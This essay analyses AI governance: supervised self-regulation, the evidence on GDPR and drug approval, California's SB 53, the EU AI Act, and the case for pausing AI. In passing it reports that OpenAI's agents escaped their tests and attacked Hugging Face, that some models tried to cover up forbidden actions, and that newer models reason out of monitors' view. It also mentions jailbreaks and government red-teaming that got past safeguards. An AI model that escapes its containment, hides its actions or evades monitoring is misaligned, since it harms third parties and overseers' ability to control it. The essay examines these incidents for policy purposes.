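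Judging a regulator by its results is hardest for the worst dangers. A government can count car crashes and see within a year or two which regulator's customers have too many. But if a lax regulator let its customers run a 5 percent chance of catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of no catastrophe after ten years. The expert group would therefore have to judge the regulator's methods instead, and Thomas objects that this means repeating much of the regulator's work.

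The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark admit that a field with only two or three companies could not support several competing regulators. With half a dozen frontier developers and three regulators, each regulator would have about two customers. Losing one would cost it half its income, so it would have a strong reason not to fail either customer's model. Hadfield and Clark's system looks much better suited to the thousands of companies that use AI in hiring, banking or cars.

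A milder version is closer to becoming law. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, support an Ohio bill that would let developers have a licensed organisation verify their systems. If a verified developer were sued, the court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would give developers a good reason to take part, but the developers that most need checking, those least worried about lawsuits, could stay out.

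### Making developers pay for one another's accidents

None of the three plans would copy the nuclear industry's shared liability. The earlier example of a $50 billion accident shows what shared liability could add. The developer refused to buy a $300 million measure that would have cut the risk by one percentage point, because it was worth only $100 million to the company.

If five other developers each had to contribute $8 billion after the accident, the measure would save each of them 1 percent of that, or $80 million, for a total of $400 million. They would have a strong reason to send in inspectors and insist that the careless company buy it. With the $100 million that the company itself would save, the industry's savings would equal the full $500 million that the measure is worth to society.

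Thomas considers a similar idea and thinks it would lead developers to build an industry regulator anyway, but through bargains hidden from the public. Rivalry between developers would be another obstacle. INPO can borrow engineers from one power company to inspect another, but OpenAI would be unlikely to let Google's staff examine its newest model, and Google might exaggerate a danger to slow OpenAI down. The inspectors would have to come from somewhere neutral. The companies would also need to have the money when an accident happens, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt all six or leave nobody able to collect.

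## What binding rules and government action have done

All three plans for supervised self-regulation need government backing, but opponents of AI legislation argue that government rules usually cost more than they are worth. Economists have tested that claim in detail on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies can do with personal data and requires them to keep it secure. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its annual revenue, whichever is larger.

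### Apps that disappeared and apps that never arrived

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared as the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. They estimate that having fewer apps to choose from would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent.

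That estimate is high because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total, so the missing apps probably included some that would have become popular. If developers could predict success, a costly law would remove only the apps that nobody was going to use.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had just begun its first large removal of outdated apps. The decline started almost two months before the law took effect, when Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day. Apple's store had no comparable drop. The law therefore probably caused the loss of far fewer than a third of all apps.

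The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because it also happened in Apple's store. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. These answers suggest a real effect, though perhaps a smaller one than 47 percent. However, the survey missed developers who had gone out of business, and the law covered every app with European users, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

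### Investment and large companies

Jia, Jin and Wagman studied venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019 and found that after the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals in the EU was 26.1 percent lower relative to the United States. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reported that the number of EU deals was roughly flat while it grew elsewhere, so the finding does not necessarily mean that European investment fell by a quarter, as some people have read it. If both regions start with 100 deals a month, and America rises to 135 while Europe stays at 100, Europe's total is 26 percent lower than America's even though it has not fallen. The gap could be due to the law holding Europe back or to unrelated growth in America.

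The details suggest that the law was at least part of the cause. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the relative fall was larger, at about 31 percent, for companies that relied heavily on data. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared data-heavy industries with other industries on each side of the Atlantic, so a general American boom would not skew the result. They found a 19.2 percent relative decline in European funding rounds that had American investors and no EU ones.

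Jia and colleagues caution against applying their results to other laws. They also point out that a country can attract investment by keeping its rules lax, even if every country would be better off with strict ones. Governments can therefore race each other much as AI developers do, which is a good argument for an international agreement such as Burnham's compact.

The law also helped some large companies at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* covered more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, especially Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators scrutinised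 most closely. This supports the worry that regulation favours large firms.

### What the privacy law achieved

The benefits are harder to measure. GDPR requires companies to tell people when a data breach puts them at high risk. *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), a study by CNIL, the French regulator that enforces the law, estimates that this provision alone has produced benefits of between €585 million and €1.4 billion in the EU.

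CNIL used two earlier studies, which found that such notices reduce identity theft by 2.5 percent and 6.1 percent, and a survey of 6,394 Europeans about what online crime had cost them. Its high estimate is about 2.4 times its low one, almost the same as the ratio between the two studies' figures, so the range seems to depend mostly on which study is right.

CNIL has an interest in showing that its work is useful, and some of its evidence is weak. The share of French companies that had updated their security procedures in the past year rose from 14.2 percent in 2015 to 18.3 percent in 2019, then fell to 12.1 percent in 2022. That looks more like a one-off effort to comply than a lasting improvement. But CNIL may also have understated the benefits, because it counted only one crime and one provision and did not try to put a price on privacy itself.

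Economists have measured these benefits and the costs in different ways and left out much of both, so nobody can simply subtract one from the other. Anyone who says the GDPR clearly was or was not worth it is relying partly on how much they value privacy.

The app studies are also a poor guide to the AI laws in California and New York. The GDPR applies to one-person app developers as well as to Google, whereas the two states impose their strictest AI duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The studies are more relevant to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which will apply to many smaller companies.

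CNIL argues that a company with no legal duty to disclose breaches may do best to admit small ones and hide large ones, because disclosing a large breach damages its reputation most. This argument applies well to AI developers.

### Drug approval: the costs of delay and of mistakes

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only a handful in the United States. This is a rare case in which people can see what a regulator prevented, because other countries had allowed the drug to be sold.

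Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay in favour of faster approval, recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 finding that this extra requirement had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. The FDA had already stopped thalidomide under the older law, so strict supervision can be well worth having even when adding to it is not.

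Thirty years later, Congress let drug companies pay fees in return for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe was about 56,000 years.

The harm from one drug, the painkiller Vioxx, may be enough to overturn that result. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Epidemiologists later estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 heart attacks in the United States, of which 44 percent, or nearly 39,000, were fatal. If each victim lost ten years of life, the total loss was about 390,000 years, more than the highest estimate of the years that faster reviews had saved.

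Philipson and colleagues relied on side effects that people reported to the FDA, but most side effects go unreported. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have caught the problem, so the fees may not be to blame.

Later evidence is also mixed. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA allowed early between 2012 and 2020. Patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, gained about 76,000 years of life, which cost the programme an extra $20.1 billion. But drugs given priority review were twice as likely to need label changes afterwards, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*.

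Delay in approving AI models could also lead to deaths if the models would have helped doctors or drug researchers. But the FDA can require a trial in which some patients get a drug and others do not, and no such trial exists for a model that might escape its developer's control. An AI regulator would therefore have far less information when weighing the harm from delay against the danger from the model.

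### California's first year

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and its main visible result is a set of published safety frameworks. The largest developers had published theirs by the time the act took effect, and Anthropic wrote a separate one to comply. Most of these developers already had something similar, so the law did more to change the consequences of ignoring a framework than to get developers to write one.

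*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the state checks what they disclose. The law's supporters never expected it to solve the problem by itself.

By that standard, the law failed its most important test so far. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require a death, an injury or harm from an actual catastrophe.

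The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought the breach might meet some of the conditions for this kind, but was much less sure that it met them all. LawAI also criticised the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe as exceptionally high for a light reporting duty, since governments would want to hear about a danger before it caused mass harm.

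Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request, if this increased the risk of serious harm. It fits what OpenAI's agents did much more closely than SB 53's definition does. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

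OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, so the public did not lose much this time. But another company may not disclose one, and a reporting law is most useful when a company would rather not report.

The law has given the state some information it did not have before. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel through which the state receives these summaries and the incident reports. The public does not yet know how many incidents companies have reported, because the office's first anonymised annual summary is not due until 2027.

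No penalty under the act is publicly known. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Such a dispute is hard to settle when the accused company wrote the rule, and vague wording favors the company.

No developer appears to have published what the law has cost it. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, so the law has evidently not driven them out of California. AEI is a research group that generally favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Support from such a group is a sign of how mild the law is. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that other states are copying the law.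 No one has yet shown that it makes models safer.

### Forecasts and facts about the EU AI Act

Researchers were estimating the cost of the EU AI Act before it became law. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up for a high-risk product. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used these figures to forecast a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Some of the people who worked on the study objected that the estimates applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to companies not already taking such precautions.

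These are all forecasts. The duties on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody has measured what they cost or prevent.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a *code of practice*, under which they assess severe risks, report serious incidents and send the Commission a report on each new model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

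So far, most leading Western developers have clearly preferred accepting these rules to fighting them, and they still sell their models in Europe. It is much less clear that the code has made the models safer. Most of the signatories had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and they send their reports to the Commission, so outsiders cannot check how honest or useful the reports are. Meta, which did not sign, could serve as a comparison, but a single company that differs from the others in many ways is weak evidence.

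### A compliance bill on either side of New York's threshold

Nobody has published the real costs of complying with New York's RAISE Act, so the figures here are invented. If compliance takes ten employees who cost $400,000 a year each, plus $1 million a year for outside lawyers and advisers, the total is $5 million a year.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Do the strictest duties apply? |
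|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | $600 million | 0.8% | Yes |
| Start-up | $20 million | 25% | No |

The exemption therefore answers Sacks's complaint about fixed costs, as far as this law is concerned.

The threshold also creates a smaller problem, because a company with revenue just under $500 million would make less money if it grew slightly. If it keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, it would need $50 million of extra sales to earn back the $5 million, so it would be worse off until its revenue passed $550 million. This would matter in a slow-growing industry, but successful AI developers grow so fast that few of them would stop growing to avoid it.

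The fines are a bigger weakness. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, a fifth of the yearly cost in this example. A company that cared only about the fine would save money by ignoring the law. But customers, investors and courts would also react to a violation, and their reactions probably do more than the fine to make large developers comply.

### Whether governments can supervise AI

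Officials need to understand the models to enforce even a well-written law. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also reported that developers were improving their safeguards. One such attack took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

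The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Congress gave its predecessor only $10 million for 2024. Yet in 2025 CAISI staff found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had thought attackers could not exploit the weaknesses, but CAISI combined them with another attack and took control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

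These findings are good evidence that governments can understand frontier AI, but weaker evidence that they can supervise it. The developers invited the testers, and neither institute can demand access to a model or block its release. Finding a flaw that a company wants to fix is also easier than proving one that it denies. Despite its technical skill, the British institute did not keep its own test agents off the public internet this summer.

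Governments also compete with developers for the same few people. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 reports. Another went to Anthropic, and an adviser on the paper went to OpenAI. Three examples are too few to prove much, but they show how the same people can help design the rules, enforce them and work for the companies that must obey them. This movement gives the state expertise but puts its independence at some risk.

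### The export-control dispute of June 2026

In the clearest case of the American government acting against a frontier model, the administration used export controls rather than a safety law. In June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the step that Beier and MacCarthy objected to. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. Officials can apply them to a single company by letter, without a vote in Congress and without having to publish their reasons.

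The episode weakens the argument that government is too slow to supervise AI, because officials who can act by letter can move faster than any developer's board. It also shows that a country without an AI law can still regulate AI, in ways that companies find hard to predict or challenge.

The officials acted quickly, but the public has not seen the evidence they relied on, so outsiders cannot tell whether they prevented a serious harm, overreacted or had some other motive. Export controls are also badly suited to the job. They govern who may receive a technology, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

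Beier and MacCarthy conclude that Congress should hold export orders to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation. Otherwise, they warn, the administration could bypass a new AI law by issuing an export order by letter. Without an AI law, officials keep that power and face fewer limits on it, though people who distrust this administration sometimes cite the dispute as a reason not to have one.

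### How much risk a rule has to remove

Studies can measure the effects of data protection and drug rules because breaches and illnesses are common. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so the data would not show whether a rule had prevented one. The benefit of blocking thalidomide was visible because countries that allowed the drug suffered the harm. A disaster caused by an AI system might spread across borders and leave no unharmed country for comparison.

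A simple calculation can still show how much a rule would have to achieve to be worth its cost. Suppose six developers each spend $5 million a year complying with a transparency law, for a total of $30 million. If the accident they fear would do $50 billion of damage, the law pays for itself by cutting the yearly chance of that accident by 0.06 percentage points. No study of six companies could detect such a small change, but someone who thinks a catastrophe is quite unlikely could still find the law worth having.

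A rule that slows development has to reduce risk much more than a cheap reporting rule does to justify its cost. If a compulsory wait before using each new model cost the economy $10 billion a year in lost progress, it would have to cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by 20 percentage points to break even. If the accident would instead do $5 trillion of damage, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough. The case for cheap reporting rules therefore holds under a wide range of views about AI risk, while the case for slowing development depends heavily on how bad people think the worst outcome could be.

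Regulators can also learn from near misses, as aviation authorities do. Since nobody can count the catastrophes a rule has prevented, they can measure how often agents escape their tests and how long companies take to notice, and check whether both figures improve after a rule takes effect. California could have started collecting this data with the Hugging Face break-in if its law had required a report.

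## The argument that safeguards are not enough without a pause

A cheap reporting law can be worth having even if it removes very little risk. Supporters of a pause think the danger from AI is too great, and the available safeguards too unreliable, for such rules to be enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to check that it is safe.
2. The worst failure would be permanent, so nobody could learn from it and try again.
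3. Developers cannot show that their safeguards would hold against a dangerously capable system before they have built one.
4. Neither self-regulation nor ordinary supervision would therefore prevent the worst failure, and developers should stop making AI more capable until they can show that it is safe.

Regulators usually learn from accidents. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft after a crash and order the manufacturer to fix it, but under the second premise, AI regulators could not rely on fixing problems after an accident. A licence would not help much either if the official granting it has no reliable test to apply.

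The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a pause would work and leave the world safer than careful development would. Someone could accept all three premises and still reject a pause because they expect rivals to ignore it.

### What the campaigners have asked for

In March 2023, Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. The proposal did not cover existing products or most AI research, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 31,000 people signed, but the leading developers kept training and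 no government made them stop.

In October 2025 the institute launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, this time with no fixed end date. The ban would last until the public strongly supported going ahead and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and stay in control, as the AI Safety Newsletter reported. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Companies could still train anything short of superintelligence, although nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins.

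Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, want developers to stop well before that line. In a 2025 book they argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers including Scher and Abecassis, sets out a draft treaty based on this view. The United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, and the halt could last for decades if necessary.

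*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. It would punish people who break the rules with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty."

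The proposed definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could describe some models already on sale. The new department would also supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, so a court that read the definition literally might order companies to delete products that people use every day.

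Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

A much larger group of staff has asked for less. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed so far by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. The signers want governments to have this option, but do not say that governments should use it now.

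### Whether safety checks are keeping up

Developers can monitor a model from the outside, by reading its answers and written reasoning, or from the inside, by inspecting the numbers it computes. Outside monitoring is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases the newer model is more capable and its developer has less to read, as the first premise predicts.

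*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a model's internal activity means, so that people can monitor the model from the inside. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

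In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from full reverse-engineering. Anthropic changed course partly because it needed interpretability to investigate real misconduct, including models' attempts to cover up forbidden actions, so these changes are not simply admissions of defeat. But two leading teams have moved their main effort away from completely explaining a model, which would have been the best available proof that it was safe.

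Progress has been clearer in stopping people from misusing models. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In February it set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all those outsiders combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it succeeded on 6 October, almost three months early. The British institute's finding that a successful attack took far longer on a newer model also suggests that these safeguards are improving.

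Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and a filter that stops a terrorist from getting help does not stop a model from acting on its own. The result still counts against a strong version of the first premise, because much of the testing was automated. If better AI is also better at testing, some kinds of safety checking can speed up along with capability.

Even Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts they would work on much more capable ones.

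### Failures that nobody could undo

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, surveillance or even new biological weapons. They think a system that could permanently take power from people is a different kind of danger. Such a system might kill everyone to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that took no account of human survival.

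No event in 2026 directly tested this premise. Hugging Face recovered from the attack by OpenAI's agents, and the world would presumably recover from the internet takeover that Amodei fears. Human extinction would be permanent, so the disagreement is about how likely it is.

Scher and colleagues report that Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023 and that Amodei has put it at 10 to 25 percent. They argue that even 10 percent is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. But nobody can check a 10 percent estimate for an event that has never happened and could happen only once, which is a reason to distrust both the figure and anyone who is sure the risk is close to zero.

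### Whether weaker models can teach developers about stronger ones

The third premise is that developers cannot safely test whether a model would seize power if it could. They can test whether a model refuses to help with a weapon by asking it for that help, but the other test would require giving it a real opportunity to seize power, which nobody should do. A weaker model may behave well only because it has no chance of succeeding at anything worse.

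Amodei thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from weaker models. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he considers them an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. That insight helps his case only if more capable models fail in roughly the same ways. Studying weaker models would not reveal a new kind of failure that first appears at the level of capability where it is dangerous.

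The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. OpenAI's agents revealed a dangerous tendency while they were still too weak to do lasting damage, which is how learning from weaker models should work. But a gradual increase in danger is useful only if someone notices and acts on it. Agents had been breaking loose inside OpenAI since May, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien note in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), a review of the year since the book appeared.

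Developers also hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be clever enough to solve the problem, and systems that are clever enough may be too dangerous to trust. They point out that developers still cannot reliably stop jailbreaks or cheating on tests, which should be much easier problems.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes progress in making AI safe, skill at judging how dangerous it is, and the ability to hold development back. Better judgment of the danger would allow a later and shorter halt, because governments would know when AI was approaching the dangerous level. Scher and colleagues think nobody has that skill, so they want to stop early and accept that this may be too soon.

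Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, an outside researcher, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI's help. It isn't yet possible to test who is right, because nobody knows how much safety research remains.

### Amodei's three objections

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The heads of both companies therefore accept that developers should stop under some conditions, but they disagree with the campaigners about whether those conditions already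 exist. The companies would also decide for themselves when the conditions had been met.

Supporters of a pause largely accept that the first objection, about authoritarian rivals, is a reason not to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so their treaty requires China to take part from the start. Lifland wants the United States to pause immediately, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

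"Infeasible" is partly a political judgment, and politics can change. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government has the will to sign their treaty. The two countries have started to cooperate a little, and Amodei praises the White House for taking steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline requires far less cooperation than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

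The strength of the second objection, about lost benefits, depends on the size of the danger. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a halt delayed it by one year. The delay would result in 6 million more deaths, equal to 0.075 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Among people alive today, the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

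Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent will think a year of good safety research could easily reduce it enough to justify the delay. Someone who puts it at 0.01 percent cannot justify the delay this way, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer lives than would be lost to the delay. The calculation also leaves out other benefits of AI, such as less poverty. But most proposals for a pause would let people keep using existing models and benefiting from them.

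The third objection denies the argument's conclusion by holding that people can build AI safely. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The evidence on monitoring makes Amodei's claim harder to believe about future models than about current ones.

### Unused chips and lost investment

Some critics argue that a pause would make later progress dangerously sudden. Altman made a version of this argument in February 2023, when he wrote that building advanced AI sooner would leave less unused computing power to speed up later progress. During a halt, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. Suppose that each year the number of chips doubled and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third. After three years, a developer could use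 eight times as many chips, and each could do the work of 27 chips at the start of the halt, so the developer could do 216 times as much. The first model after the halt could then skip several generations that people would otherwise have had time to study.

Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limits in small steps when the halt ended. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods, which in this example would cut the increase from 216-fold to eightfold. The objection applies much more strongly to a halt that would stop only training and has no plan for restarting.

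By contrast, wolajacy (2026) argues in the LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would frighten investors and leave only the slow, general improvement of computer chips to drive progress. wolajacy fears that humanity might then never build superintelligence, and considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

These objections are hard to combine, because if investors fled, companies would buy far fewer chips, leaving less unused computing power when the halt ended. The fear that a temporary halt could become permanent deserves more attention. The 2025 statement does not define "broad scientific consensus" or name anyone to decide when it exists, so a few determined opponents could keep the ban going indefinitely.

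Finally, some researchers think the danger is overstated. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt, and would put many defences outside the model. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. This reply is convincing for some weapons, but it does not show that an AI system will try to take over.

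### When a delay lowers the risk

A pause lowers the total risk only if something improves while it lasts. Suppose building superintelligence today carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and each year of safety research during a pause removed a fifth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that each year of the pause added 0.5 percentage points of risk from secret projects that ignored it. The table shows the sum of the two risks.

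| Length of halt | Total risk if safety research succeeds | Total risk if it achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| 3 years | 6.6% | 11.5% |
| 7 years | 5.6% | 13.5% |
| 20 years | 10.1% | 20% |

In the middle column, research lowers the risk by 2 percentage points in the first year, while the secret projects raise it by 0.5. By the eighth year research lowers it by only about 0.4 points, less than the secret projects add, so the best length for the halt is seven years. A halt of 20 years does slightly more harm than good.

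In the last column, the halt makes things worse from the start. If research achieved nothing and there were no secret projects, the risk would stay at 10 percent however long developers waited. The halt would only postpone the danger, though people might still value the extra years.

These figures are invented, and small changes to them matter a lot. If there were no secret projects, every extra year of a pause would help as long as research kept succeeding. Research might also slow if scientists learned everything they could from today's models and had no newer ones to study. Scher and colleagues, who allow for some of this uncertainty, think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they would prepare for a long halt that governments could end early.

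### Whether one company should stop first

Supporters of a worldwide pause disagree about whether a careful company should stop before its rivals agree to. The writer Scott Alexander thinks it should keep its lead in case a global pause proves impossible. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, proposes that careful companies then devote their whole lead to safety research at the last possible moment, with help from AI that is almost superintelligent. He calls this plan dangerous but cannot think of a better one if the race is not stopped.

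Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could stop conditionally. In the version Irving defends, the company would halt its work on capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed. Irving also doubts that a promise to stop once others stop would be easier for companies to make, because keeping it would mean acting on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies rarely do.

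Under the table's assumptions, a company with a six-month lead that spent all of it on safety research at the end would reduce the risk from 10 to 8.94 percent. If it instead spent two of those months on an early pause that nobody joined and that taught it nothing, it could reduce the risk only to 9.28 percent, which is 0.34 percentage points higher. But if the early pause led to a seven-year worldwide halt, the risk would fall to 5.6 percent. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely the early pause is to lead to that halt, since the attempt would be worth making if the chance were better than about 9 percent.

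Alexander could fairly object that research in the final months would be worth more than this calculation assumes, because much better AI would be available to help. A failed pause would then mean a greater loss. Irving could answer that staff would also do useful safety work during the early pause. If that work were as valuable as later work, the lab would lose nothing by trying.

### How inspectors could check a halt

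Governments would be unlikely to agree to a pause if they could not check that others had paused too. Most plans for checking rely on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

Tracking chips is more practical than searching for hidden data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Its appendix lists methods that will work only if research on them begins early. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to fund similar research, so people who disagree about a pause can still agree on developing verification tools.

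Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would check whether the chips in those facilities were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. In the longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they expect large data centres to be easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably know where they are.

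The limit of 16 chips makes cheating slow. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and about a week to reach 10²², the level above which training needs approval.

Better methods would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years someone could do with 10²² operations what takes 10²⁴ today, without needing an inspector's approval. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training, although they say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

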